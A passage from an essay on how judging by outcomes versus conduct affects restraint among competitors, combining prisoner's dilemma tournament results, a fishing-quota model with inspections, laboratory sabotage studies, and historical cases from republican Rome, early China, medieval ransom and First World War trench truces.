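Rand and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this argument, because the computer fixed the error rate at one in eight and participants couldn't lower it. Once a player knew the partner's intention, the outcome gave no further information about how the partner would behave, so judging by outcomes could only add noise. The finding that people cooperate better when they judge by intentions therefore applies to accidents that nobody could have prevented. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge, or how careful they would be, if they could pay to reduce the error rate.

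People may be readier to excuse a bad result when the player seems to have had less control over it. In a small online test, Rand and colleagues described the same random process to 96 people in two ways. People rated a bad result 2.27 out of 7 for how intentional it was when it was described as an error that changed the player's move, and 3.33 when it was described as the result of a lottery the player had chosen.

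The case for judging by outcomes is therefore strongest when the agent can do a lot to prevent bad results and others can't check whether it did, and weakest when results depend mostly on luck. As *s*<sub>R</sub> and *s*<sub>V</sub> get closer, the value of standing needed to deter a violation grows without limit. With chances of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, it is 11.1. Penalties of that size also fall on careful people, and some of them will refuse to tow anybody in bad weather. Compensation does less harm than lost standing in such cases, because it can match the size of the damage and the money goes to the person who suffered it.

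People in the harbour can often do better by finding out a little about conduct. If somebody inspects the broken rope, Marta can keep her good name when the rope was new and lose it when the rope was rotten. She still has the same reason to buy a good rope, but bad luck no longer harms her reputation. Fink made a similar choice when he paid men to count grain cars in Chicago, although they couldn't count the discounts.

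## What happens to restraint when standing goes to the winner?

An honour for the harbour's top boat, unlike the fish buyer's inspections, gives skippers a reason to break the rules. The damage depends partly on what counts as winning, because the agent who beats the most rivals is often not the one who earns the most.

### Winning matches and scoring points

Suppose four players hold a tournament in which each plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the others. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Three players use tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. The fourth always defects.

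Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all ten rounds and get 30 points each. When a tit-for-tat player meets the defector, it gets 0 in the first round while the defector gets 5, and both get 1 in each of the other nine rounds.

| Player | Points | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Each tit-for-tat player | 30 + 30 + 9 = 69 | 0 |
| The defector | 14 + 14 + 14 = 42 | 3 |

The defector scores the fewest points but wins the most matches. Suppose that players retire one at a time and newcomers copy whoever did best. If newcomers judge by points, a fourth tit-for-tat player replaces the defector and everyone scores 90. If they judge by wins, they copy the defector, who keeps winning as long as anyone is left to exploit. Once all four players defect, nobody wins a match and each scores 30, less than half of what the tit-for-tat players scored before.

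A tit-for-tat player can at best draw a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent. It leads on total points because it does well with partners like itself, but this advantage takes time to build up. In three-round matches, the defector would also lead on points, by 21 to 20. Tit for tat leads only if matches last at least four rounds.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, ran the first well-known iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980, and tit for tat won both on points. High scores and match wins also went to different strategies in a much larger tournament. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered 176 strategies in a tournament with 200-round matches and repeated it 50,000 times. The strategy that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches, and tit for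 tat won none. None of the fifteen highest scorers was among the fifteen strategies with the most wins. The top scorer won about 48 matches and averaged 2.96 points a round, almost as much as constant mutual cooperation would earn.

The eleven highest scorers were all programs that a computer had tuned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. They never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weak opponents. Harper and colleagues also entered two programs tuned instead to take over a population in which high scorers leave more copies of themselves. These programs learned a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other, and each won more than 130 matches. So the tuning goal strongly affected how the programs treated strangers, even though none of them was tuned to win matches.

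Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reran Axelrod's tournament with some newly discovered strategies. One of these, Extort-2, ensures that its long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff is twice its opponent's. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, so if the opponent averages 1.5, Extort-2 averages 2. A related but generous strategy, ZDGTFT-2, falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as its opponent does.

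*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) reports that the strategy that always defects won the most matches in the rerun, followed by Extort-2, but these two had the lowest average scores. ZDGTFT-2 had the highest average score without winning a match. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Prentner, 2020) adds that tit for tat came third on points. Extort-2 can guarantee itself the larger share, but there is very little to share when the opponent refuses to cooperate.

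A program can do well on both wins and points, however. Prentner's own program, which learns to predict each opponent, came first on points in a field of ten and also won five matches. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious, meaning they shouldn't try to outscore their partners. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) studied 195 strategies in about 45,600 tournaments for *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and changed the advice to "be a little bit envious". Players score more by taking advantage of an opponent who never retaliates, provided that this doesn't spoil cooperation with the others.

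The advantage of cooperating also depends on long matches, as in the four-player example. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) found in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that defecting strategies took over the top places on points once each round had about a one in ten chance of being the last. Among agents who meet only briefly, honouring the highest total may therefore reward the same behaviour as honouring the most wins.

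A cooperator can hope to earn an honour for never losing, though not one for winning the most matches. Wang and Lin work out which strategies that look back only one round can't lose in the long run. Such a strategy must never cooperate after both players have defected. Its chance of cooperating after the other player exploited it, plus its chance of cooperating after it exploited the other, must also be no more than 1. These chances are 0 and 0 for constant defection, and 0 and 1 for tit for tat, so both strategies qualify. Tit for tat can lose by one exchange, but this makes no difference to the average over a long match.

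### Paying people to finish ahead

Computer programs have no incentive to win unless somebody selects them for winning. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, tested how people play when they have one. In the experiment, 102 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for money, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Some pairs had no prize for finishing ahead. In others, one player, chosen at random and known to both, could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead of the partner. In the rest, either player could earn it.

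| | No bonus | One player eligible | Both eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were cooperative | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, before any bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Both players earned less from the game itself when a bonus was at stake. Players who exploited their partners to get the €10 bonus earned less from the game than the generous players in pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only when the bonus was added. Their partners often defected in protest, even though this reduced their own earnings. The exploiters still didn't become more cooperative in the later rounds, since the bonus could make up for what the protest lost them.

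Becks and Milinski also asked the students whether they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players in pairs without a bonus a 2.0, and gave exploiters who were the only ones eligible for the bonus a 5.1. When both players were eligible, exploiters got 3.5 and the people they had beaten got 3.8, which is not a reliable difference. People seem to hold hard play against a partner less when they are competing for the same bonus. But with only eight to ten pairs in each condition, the evidence is only suggestive.

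Exploiting a partner can also be profitable without a bonus. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, and in more than half of cases it averaged more than mutual cooperation would have. People may have seen no point in protesting because they did not expect a machine to give in.

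### Restraint when a violator can lose the win

Even if the top boat receives an honour, Marta may keep to the quota if violators risk losing the honour. To cover this, the condition for restraint from the fish buyer's case needs one more term. Like the original, the extended condition is a simple illustration, not a published result.

Let *d* be the chance that an inspector detects a violation and strikes out the success it produced. When this happens, nobody gets the honour that season. A violator then wins and keeps the honour with chance (1 − *d*)*s*<sub>V</sub>, and restraint is at least as good as violation if

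δ[*s*<sub>R</sub> − (1 − *d*)*s*<sub>V</sub>]ΔV ≥ *g*.

Suppose Marta and Joel are equally good fishers and the extra crates earn just enough to cover the cost of landing them, so *g* = 0 and only the honour matters. If both keep to the quota, or both go over it, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one goes over, that fisher finishes first 70 per cent of the time.

If Joel keeps to the quota, Marta's chance of winning is 0.5 if she does the same and 0.7 if she goes over. Restraint is then best if *d* is at least 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 0.286. If Joel goes over, her chance is 0.3 with restraint and 0.5 without it, so *d* must be at least 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. The threshold is higher in this case because restraint reduces her chance of winning by two fifths, compared with two sevenths when Joel keeps to the quota.

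When *d* is below 0.286, each skipper goes over the quota whatever the other does, and when it is above 0.4, each keeps to it. Between these values, each does best by doing what the other does. If *d* is 0.35, for example, and both keep to the quota, a skipper who went over would cut their own chance of the honour from 0.5 to 0.455. If both go over, a skipper who kept to the quota alone would cut their own chance from 0.325 to 0.3. Both would have a better chance if they switched to keeping the quota together.

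The same thing can happen to a whole harbour. Suppose that each skipper competes with a randomly chosen rival, and that behaviour which wins more honours than average becomes more common (replicator dynamics). If *d* is 0.35, restraint spreads when more than 36 per cent of skippers already practise it and dies out when fewer do. This threshold is 83 per cent if *d* is 0.30 and 6 per cent if *d* is 0.39. Two harbours with the same rules and the same inspector could therefore end up with opposite customs because they started with different shares of skippers practising restraint. For the same reason, restraint may not return if a harbour relaxes its inspections for a few seasons and then restores them.

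Suppose the extra crates are profitable again, so that *g* = 1, and δ is still 0.9. The table gives the value the honour must have for restraint to be the best choice.

| Chance of detection, *d* | Rival keeps to the quota | Rival goes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no value is enough | no value is enough |
| 0.35 | 24.7 | no value is enough |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

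A more valuable honour encourages restraint only if *d* is above a threshold, which is 0.286 or 0.4 depending on the rival. Above the threshold, a restrained skipper is more likely than a violator to win the honour, so a large enough honour outweighs the profit from the extra crates. Below it, the violator is more likely to win, so a more valuable honour makes violation more attractive. If *d* is 0.2 and her rival is restrained, Marta gains 1.54 more by exceeding the quota than by keeping to it when the honour is worth 10, and 6.4 more when it is worth 100. A harbour that wants to encourage restraint should therefore make sure it can catch violators before it makes the honour more valuable.

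The outcome also depends on who gets the honour after the inspector strikes out a win. If it passes to the runner-up, and the inspector checks the runner-up in the same way, a restrained skipper benefits whenever the inspector catches a rival. The threshold for restraint then falls from 0.4 to 0.243 against a violator, but stays at 0.286 against a restrained rival, who never loses a win to the inspector. Above 0.286, restraint is now best whatever the rival does, so the harbour can no longer get stuck with everyone going over. This remedy works only if the inspector can check runners-up as reliably as winners.

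### Copying whoever did best

People often copy whoever did best last season, and this alone can lead them to harm one another, even if nobody cares about honours.

Suppose Marta and Joel are the only sellers at an auction. Each crate costs 2 to catch, and the price per crate is 14 minus the total number their two boats land. If each lands three crates, the price is 8 and each earns 18. Now suppose one of them tries landing a fourth, and the other copies whichever boat earned more.

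| Crates each lands at first | Each earns | The boat that lands one more earns | The other boat earns | Each earns after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

An ordinary self-interested skipper would go from three crates to four, because that raises her earnings from 18 to 20. She would not go from four to five, because that lowers her earnings from 16 to 15. But the fifth crate lowers the other skipper's earnings more, from 16 to 12, so the boat that landed it looks more successful. Anyone who compares only the boats' earnings will copy the mistake. The process stops at six crates each, when the price just covers the cost. A boat that landed a seventh would then lose more than its rival, and one that went back to five would earn less.

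The economist Mark Schaffer explained in 1989 that, in a small population, selection favours whatever raises an agent's payoff relative to the others'. An agent can achieve this by accepting a small loss that makes the others lose more, which biologists call spite. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that if firms in a market like this one copy the most profitable output and only occasionally experiment, in the long run they nearly always produce so much that the price equals the cost. This is good for people who buy fish, but if the sellers' restraint was protecting the stock, copying removes that protection.

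The example suggests comparing each boat with its own past as a remedy. A skipper who went from four crates to five and compared her 15 with last season's 16 would go back to four. She would still break the agreement to land three, so the remedy protects her from spite but not from ordinary temptation.

A large population can also limit spite, depending on who is harmed. Suppose Marta can give up 1 unit of payoff to make a single rival lose 3. If she has only one rival, she gains 2 on him. If she has a hundred, she gains 2 on one but falls 1 behind each of the other ninety-nine, so her payoff drops by 0.97 relative to their average. A large population gives no such protection when the harm falls on everybody, as it does when extra crates lower the auction price.

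Extortion harms one partner at a time. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortionate strategies do very well head to head but poorly in large, evolving populations, where generous strategies replace them. Becks and Milinski argue that extortioners also do poorly because they become more likely to meet each other as they spread, and two extortioners end up defecting on each other.

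### Sabotage

If Marta wants to finish ahead of Joel, cutting a hole in his net that loses him one crate helps her as much as landing one more crate herself. A larger prize for finishing first increases the reward for both actions. When only each boat's own total catch counts, cutting his net gains her nothing.

Edward Lazear, a labour economist, applied this reasoning to companies in 1989. A large pay gap between those who win a promotion and those who don't makes people work harder, but it also gives them a reason to undermine colleagues or refuse them help. A firm whose employees depend on one another may therefore do better with more equal pay.

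Sabotage is hard to study in real workplaces because people hide it. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, set up a small office where they could measure it. They paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and putting the letters inside. Each student then counted the envelopes in everyone else's box and rated their quality. A postal service letter carrier later did the same, which gave an independent measure.

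Workers in some groups earned a dollar for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In other groups, the best worker also won a $25 prize. In both cases, pay depended only on a supervisor's assessment. Another set of groups also had the prize, but pay depended on the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven other workers, so people could improve their chances of winning by marking their rivals down.

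The prize alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per person, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. When rivals' assessments counted, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to below the level without a prize. Workers in these groups credited their rivals with about two envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did, after adjusting for quality. Some of this underrating was not strategic, since people competing for the prize marked each other down by almost one envelope even when their assessments had no effect on pay. People who weren't competing were slightly generous.

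Most of the damage came from the fear of sabotage. The students assessed each other only after the work was over, so marking each other down couldn't reduce the number of envelopes they completed. But only 60 per cent of those whose pay depended on rivals expected an accurate count, compared with 88 per cent of participants overall, and workers who expected to lose credit did less work. Carpenter and colleagues' published version, from 2010, kept the main conclusion that a tournament increases effort only when there is no office politics.

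Other evidence supports this. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory study, found that effort and sabotage both rose as the gap between the winner's and the loser's wages grew. Participants sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the word "sabotage", so the norm against it still restrained them somewhat during the contest. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta of football teams whose incentive to win had increased. The teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, and the number of goals didn't change.

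The envelope experiment is especially relevant to reputation because the rivals were rating each other's work. In a harbour, the skippers fishing beside Marta know best whether she kept to the quota. A reputation based on conduct depends on what they report, and an honour that only one boat can win gives each skipper a reason to report unfavourably on the others.

False reports can also undo the effect of inspections. The condition above is for an inspector who never strikes out an honest win. Suppose that *d* is 0.35 and Joel keeps to the quota, but that rivals' accusations now lead the inspector to strike out one honest win in ten. Marta's chance of winning and keeping the honour by restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while her chance by violation is still 0.455, so she does better by violating the quota even when everybody else keeps to it.

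### A result that seems to go the other way

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) report a substantial increase in cooperation in a model that they describe as directly linking reputation to payoff. But earning more does not improve a player's reputation in this model. If it did, the result would count against much of the argument so far.

The model has 10,000 players on a network, who each play a prisoner's dilemma or a snowdrift game with their neighbours. A player's reputation starts at 0, rises by a fixed step each time they cooperate and falls by the same step each time they defect, staying between 0 and 2. Reputation therefore depends on conduct rather than payoff. The model then multiplies payoff by reputation to give a score called fitness, and players tend to copy neighbours with higher fitness than their own.

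An agent's fitness is its earnings multiplied by its reputation, which depends on whether it cooperates. A habitual defector has a reputation of 0, so its fitness is 0 however much it earns, and other agents have no reason to copy it. A steady cooperator's earnings count double. If reputation rose with earnings instead, the multiplication would increase the lead of the highest earners, whether or not they cooperated.

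The network also matters, because cooperators with cooperating neighbours earn well. The number of cooperators falls at first, but the surviving clusters can then grow. The same advantage let the three tit-for-tat players lead on points. It depends on players comparing their total earnings from all neighbours, not how many neighbours they beat.

The increase that Feng and colleagues report comes from letting players sometimes choose a move at random instead of copying a neighbour. The two features described above can't explain it, since both are present in all the runs they describe. With copying alone, cooperators die out in the prisoner's dilemma when the temptation to defect is high. When players choose at random one time in five, cooperators survive at every level of temptation. This is partly because random choices keep producing new cooperators, but Feng and colleagues note that more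 survive than random choice would explain. In the snowdrift game, random choice does harm. Copying alone can lead everybody to cooperate when temptation is low, but with random choice the share of cooperators never gets above 80 per cent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, making reputation respond more strongly to conduct increases cooperation when temptation is low and reduces it when temptation is high. Part of the reason may be that payoffs in this game can be negative. A cooperator surrounded by defectors loses points, and a good reputation multiplies the loss. With a payoff of −2 and a reputation of 2, its fitness is −4, while a defector with a reputation of 0 has a fitness of 0, so neighbours copy the defector.

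## Which codes of restraint held among soldiers and politicians who rose by winning?

Soldiers and politicians have often kept to rules that made winning harder, even when their careers depended on winning. Well-known examples come from republican Rome, early China, medieval France and the trenches of the First World War. These cases differ in what earned people standing, what they gave up by showing restraint, who could see a breach and what happened afterwards.

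### Roman generals who lost battles

In the Roman Republic, war was the best route to honour. Each year voters chose two consuls, who commanded armies, and a victorious consul came home with plunder, glory and better prospects of further office. A consul usually had only a year to win. His rivals competed for the votes of soldiers and their families, so one would expect them to use a lost battle against the man who lost it, as people did elsewhere. Athenians regularly prosecuted generals whose operations failed, and Carthaginians crucified them.

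In *Imperatores Victi*, Rosenstein (1990) counted as many as 92 Roman commanders between 390 and 49 BCE who lost to a foreign enemy, survived, and came home without a later victory to offset the defeat. At least 58 of them had lost badly. Yet the defeated commanders did about as well afterwards as men who had lost no battles. The table compares the two groups' progress from praetor to consul, the next rank up, and from consul to censor, the most coveted office.

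| | Defeated commanders | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Former consuls who became censor | 9 of 33 (27%) | about 20% of all former consuls |
| Praetors who became consul, 197–81 BCE | 6 or 7 of 18 (33–39%) | about 33% of all praetors |
| Consuls whose sons became consul, 249–50 BCE | 40–47% | about 37% of undefeated consuls |

The first two rows leave out men who went into exile or died before they could compete. If the six exiled consuls are counted as failures, the share who became censor falls to 23 per cent, which is still no worse than average.

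Quintus Marcius Philippus, for example, led his army into an ambush in northern Italy in 186 BCE and lost four thousand men. He disbanded the survivors far from Rome and stayed away until his term ended, evidently because he expected trouble. But in 169, when a war against Macedon was going badly, he became consul again and received the command by lot.

The restraint came mostly from rivals, who passed up an easy way to attack defeated commanders. Those who did attack did so publicly, in court or in an election campaign, and usually gained little. Only twelve to fourteen defeated commanders faced prosecution in those 340 years. One was Marcus Junius Silanus, whom a tribune prosecuted in 104 BCE for a defeat by the Cimbri, a northern people. The defeat was the only charge, and the Cimbri had just destroyed two more Roman armies, but all but two of Rome's thirty-five voting tribes acquitted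 him.

Rosenstein doubts that a gentlemen's agreement among senators could have lasted for centuries on its own, because an attacker would gain at once while the risk of being attacked the same way later was remote. He explains the restraint instead by Roman beliefs about defeat. Romans thought that battles depended chiefly on the favour of the gods and the quality of the soldiers, and a general had only limited control over either. They therefore treated a lost battle as weak evidence of bad conduct.

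When the Roman senate and courts had better evidence than the result of a battle, they used it. Publius Claudius Pulcher ignored bad omens before a battle in 249 BCE and lost a fleet. The senate recalled him, and a court later fined him heavily. Another court condemned Gnaeus Fulvius Flaccus for leading his men's flight from Hannibal. In 136 BCE, Marcus Aemilius Lepidus Porcina and Decimus Junius Brutus failed together at Pallantia, in Spain. Lepidus, who had attacked against the senate's orders, lost his command and paid a fine. Brutus kept his command and later celebrated a triumph, the procession that honoured a victor.

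A general judged by his conduct has less reason to cheat or gamble to avoid losing. But he can also be punished for an act that does good. Gaius Hostilius Mancinus, trapped by the Numantines in Spain in 137 BCE, saved his army by surrendering and agreeing to a treaty. Rome rejected the treaty and tried to hand him over to the Numantines, who would not take him.

Rosenstein's sample of 33 men is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15 to 45 per cent, so defeat may have done some harm that the sample is too small to reveal. The comparison groups also mix men who won battles with men who never fought one. Rosenstein accepts that voters rewarded victory, so a defeated general missed that reward even if he suffered no further penalty. But consuls drew lots for their commands, so chance partly decided who got a dangerous war. That makes the comparison fairer than if the weakest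 candidates had always received the hardest campaigns.

### How Roman restraint broke down

In 88 BCE, an assembly took the command of an eastern war away from the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla and gave it to his rival, Gaius Marius. Sulla marched his army on Rome and took the command back. According to the later historian Appian, nearly all his senior officers refused to go with him, but the soldiers followed because they wanted the war's plunder. Marius and his allies seized the city by force the next year, and Sulla did so again in 82. In 49, Julius Caesar invaded Italy rather than give up his army and face his enemies as a private citizen.

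These violations were easy to detect, but Rome had no force near the city that could have taken Sulla's win away from him. So *d*, the chance that a violator is caught and loses the win, was close to zero. His example also made restraint more dangerous for other commanders, since one who obeyed the law might now face a rival who didn't. Such a change in risk can move a community from one self-sustaining state to the other.

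Losing a political contest had become more dangerous too. After 82 BCE, Sulla published lists of enemies whom anybody could kill for a reward. Politicians have reason to accept an election defeat if they can stand again, but little reason if they expect to lose their lives or property. Failure could drive men to violence even without that threat. Catiline, who plotted to seize power in 63 BCE, justified himself largely by the honours he had failed to win and his defeats in elections for the consulship.

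Meanwhile, the Romans went on forgiving generals who lost battles. In 72 BCE, the senate removed both consuls from command of the war against Spartacus, the leader of a slave revolt, because they had done badly. Two years later, voters elected both of them censors. Romans were still forgiving defeated generals after the custom of keeping armies out of politics had broken down, so forgiveness evidently wasn't enough to preserve that custom.

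### The duke who waited at the river

Duke Xiang of Song, a state in what is now eastern China, fought the much larger state of Chu at the Hong River in 638 BCE. In the best-known account, from the *Zuozhuan*, a history written roughly three centuries later, Song's army was in line while Chu's was still crossing the river. The duke's marshal urged him to attack then, because Chu had more men. The duke refused, and refused again when the enemy had crossed but not yet formed up. Once Chu was ready, he fought and lost. His guards died and he was wounded in the thigh. When his people blamed him, he answered that a gentleman doesn't wound a man twice or capture the grey-haired, and that he would not attack an army that had not formed its ranks.

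The duke gave up his best chance of winning by holding back. Everyone on both banks could see his restraint, but nobody was in a position to reward it. Chu had not held back in return, and no third party came to help Song because of its duke's good name. Qi, to the north, took advantage of Song's weakness and besieged one of its towns the following spring, and the duke died that summer.

Later writers disagreed about him. The *Gongyang* commentary praises his conduct as worthy of King Wen, a revered founder of the Zhou dynasty. The *Guliang* commentary condemns him in its chapter on the year of his death (*xi gong er shi san nian* on the Chinese Text Project), saying that he failed to train his people for war and so abandoned his army. Mao Zedong mocked his scruples in a 1938 lecture on how to fight Japan. The Chinese Text Project dates the *Gongyang* commentary to the Western Han dynasty,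 which began in 206 BCE, so its praise was written at least four centuries after he died. The hope of being praised after death may persuade some rulers to show restraint, but it can't protect their armies.

The duke may never have made his speech. The oldest record, in the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, the court chronicle of the neighbouring state of Lu, gives only the battle and the result. Brooks and Brooks (2010), in *Defeat in the Chun/Chyou*, note that the chronicle has about 500 entries on military operations and never uses the word "victory". They conclude that the court cared about military advantage, not chivalry. They also point out that the *Zuozhuan* repeatedly explains defeats by a ruler's failure to take good advice. It includes such a story about a battle Lu fought in the same year, and Brooks and Brooks think its author invented both the story and the defeat.

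Even so, the chronicle's wording may preserve traces of a real code. It has a special term for defeat in a "battle", which Brooks and Brooks suggest required both sides to have their chariots drawn up. Losing one disgraced a commander, but being caught unprepared did not. If they are right, attacking a half-formed army could have saved Song without earning the duke credit for winning a battle, and restraint would have been part of what people counted as winning. But this is a hypothesis based on the pattern of entries, and only 23 of the 500 entries record battles of this kind. Most of the fighting consisted of raids and skirmishes, in which commanders apparently took any advantage they could.

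### Qin's ranks for enemy heads

By the fourth century BCE, large infantry armies had replaced the chariot forces of Duke Xiang's time. In the western state of Qin, the minister Shang Yang set up a system that let common soldiers rise in rank by killing enemies. According to the *Book of Lord Shang*, a soldier who took the head of an armoured enemy gained one rank, along with farmland and a plot for a house. An officer commanding a hundred men gained a rank if his men took at least thirty-three heads. Even the ruler's relatives lost their privileged status if they had no military merit.

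Where soldiers were promoted for taking heads, a soldier who spared an enemy or stopped to help a wounded comrade gave up a chance of promotion. Officials could tell from a head that somebody had died, but not who had killed him, whose side he had been on, or whether he had surrendered first.

Qin officials made some attempt to check soldiers' claims to the heads they presented. The *Book of Lord Shang* prescribes displaying the heads and checking them for three days before confirming any ranks. Legal texts from the tomb of a Qin official, buried at Shuihudi around 217 BCE, include a model report of a soldier who wounded another with his sword to steal a head. In a second report, two soldiers claim the same head. The officials examine its wounds and ask units with missing men to send somebody to identify it, presumably in case it came from their own side. These checks made it harder to steal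 heads or kill comrades for them, but did nothing to protect enemies who had laid down their weapons.

The third-century BC philosopher Han Fei, who admired much of Shang Yang's programme, objected to rewarding soldiers with government posts. He argued that cutting off heads takes courage and strength, which no more qualify a man to govern than to practise medicine. He was criticising the use of one measured result as evidence of general ability.

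The written record makes it hard to say how much killing the system caused. Parts of the *Book of Lord Shang* date from after Shang Yang's death, and some passages may describe what its writers wanted instead of what officials did. Sima Qian wrote the main narrative history under the dynasty that replaced Qin, when writers often used Qin as a warning against cruelty. He reports that a Qin general killed about 400,000 prisoners after the battle of Changping in 260 BCE. Most historians doubt the number, and he gives the motive as fear of a revolt, not a desire for promotion. The Shuihudi texts are better evidence because officials wrote them for practical use. They confirm that soldiers fought one another over heads, but they don't show how soldiers treated prisoners.

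### Why knights spared one another

In medieval western Europe, a knight who captured another could make money by keeping him alive. By the fourteenth century, a common standard for a fair ransom was one year's income from the captive's lands. If an English archer on sixpence a day captured a knight whose lands brought in £40 a year, the ransom would equal 1,600 days of the archer's pay. He would normally owe his captain a third, which would still leave him more than a thousand days' pay.

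A captor who killed his prisoner lost the ransom, so the custom worked even when nobody was watching. The custom also gave knights a reason to surrender before they had done their captors much harm, and each side held prisoners it could mistreat in retaliation.

Reputation mattered more after the battle. A captor often let his prisoner go home to raise his ransom, with only his word as security. If the prisoner didn't pay, the captor could shame him by displaying the prisoner's coat of arms upside down in public, or sue him in a military court. This could be a serious threat to people who lived by their honour and might need to surrender again. A knight's reputation for keeping his word also didn't depend on who had won the battle, since he could lose and still keep his promise.

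The custom of ransom left out most people in a medieval war. Archers, infantry and townsmen could rarely pay enough to make them worth guarding, so soldiers often killed them. Knights who spared one another still burned villages and seized peasants' food. Men whom the custom didn't protect had little reason to respect it. The Flemish townsmen who beat a French army at Courtrai in 1302 had orders to take no prisoners, and killed hundreds of knights. Kings could also suspend the custom. The French army raised the oriflamme, a red banner, to signal that it would spare nobody.

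### Why Henry V killed his prisoners

On 25 October 1415, Henry V's English army beat a larger French force at Agincourt and took many prisoners. Some of them were still close to the fighting when the English heard of a new attack. Chroniclers disagree about whether the attackers were the last French division, which had not yet fought, or raiders plundering the English baggage. Henry ordered his men to kill the prisoners, except a few of the highest rank.

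Jean Le Fèvre and Jean de Wavrin, who were both at the battle as young men and later chronicled it, report that the captors refused because they would lose their ransoms. Henry therefore gave the task to an esquire with two hundred archers.

At Agincourt, the captors' incentives differed from King Henry's. Any one prisoner added very little to the danger that the prisoners would rearm and attack from behind, but he was worth a fortune to his captor. Each captor was therefore better off keeping his own prisoner, even if he would have liked the others to kill theirs. Henry had to consider the danger from all the prisoners together, and he stood to lose his army. Ransom protected captives as long as the people who would receive the money decided whether to kill them, but Henry overruled the captors.

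Henry suffered little for ordering the prisoners killed. Most writers of the time, including French ones, did not condemn him, and some blamed the Frenchmen whose attack had alarmed the English. The custom of ransom also survived. Nobody knows how many prisoners died, but the English still had many to take home, and soldiers in France went on ransoming each other for decades. Contemporaries apparently treated the order as an exception that danger justified. It is impossible to say whether they would have been as forgiving if Henry had lost.

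### Truces in the trenches

On the Western Front in the First World War, the same units often faced each other for weeks, and many of them stopped trying to kill one another. Some held their fire at mealtimes or treated particular places as safe. Tony Ashworth described these truces in 1980 from letters, archives and interviews with veterans. Robert Axelrod, who had run the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, made them the main historical example in his 1984 book on cooperation. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, by the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), later compared the two accounts.

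Senior commanders constantly pressed the troops to attack, so a unit that kept a truce was breaking their rules. Soldiers had to seem warlike to their own headquarters and harmless to the enemy, so they fired in a routine way, for example by shelling the same spot at the same hour every day. Headquarters could count the shells but couldn't easily tell that the gunners meant to miss. The enemy could tell, and knew when to avoid that spot. Marksmen might also shoot up an empty barn to show what they could do if the truce ended.

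The enemy noticed a real breach at once and typically retaliated about three times as hard. Breaches were common, so both sides needed ways to stop the retaliation from escalating. Soldiers came to see the local rules as moral, and experienced men taught the rules to newcomers, so a truce could outlast everyone who had started it.

Commanders then began to order frequent raids on enemy trenches. Headquarters could check that a raid had taken place, because a successful one brought back prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. Ashworth quotes a soldier's short story in which the British, under orders to raid, try to buy a volunteer prisoner from the Germans with money and a stray dog. The Germans refuse but offer a fresh corpse, on condition that the British bury it decently. Headquarters gets a body, and the raid "officially" happens. Actual soldiers found no way to fake a raid, and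 the raids they carried out brought revenge.

Close monitoring strengthens whichever norm the people who control rewards and punishments want to enforce. Better inspection helps restraint in the harbour because the inspector wants boats to keep to the quota. The inspectors in the trenches wanted to end a norm of restraint, and better evidence helped them do it.

Raids only partly explain why truces were limited. Ashworth estimates that truces existed about a quarter of the time, and most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased. Tunnelling under enemy trenches also ended some truces, as did quarrels between front-line troops and other parts of the same army. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had different attitudes and incentives. This fits the idea that restraint is harder for people whose standing depends on success in fighting, but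 elite units also had a different role in the war.

### Did soldiers gain by shooting?

Axelrod argued that the two sides were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which shooting was defection. Each side was tempted to shoot because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous in any major battle, but the units held back because they expected to face each other again the next day.

The statistician Gelman argued in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that this misdescribes the soldiers' payoffs, as the political scientist Joanne Gowa had in a 1986 review. A soldier was immediately safer if he held his fire, because shooting gave away his position. Suppose that a quiet day carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and that shooting raised it to 3 in 1,000. Killing one of several hundred enemies would make a later battle only slightly less dangerous for him. He would therefore do best to hold his fire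 whatever the other side did, even if he expected to leave the next day. On this view, the soldiers faced no dilemma and would have held their fire without the threat of retaliation.

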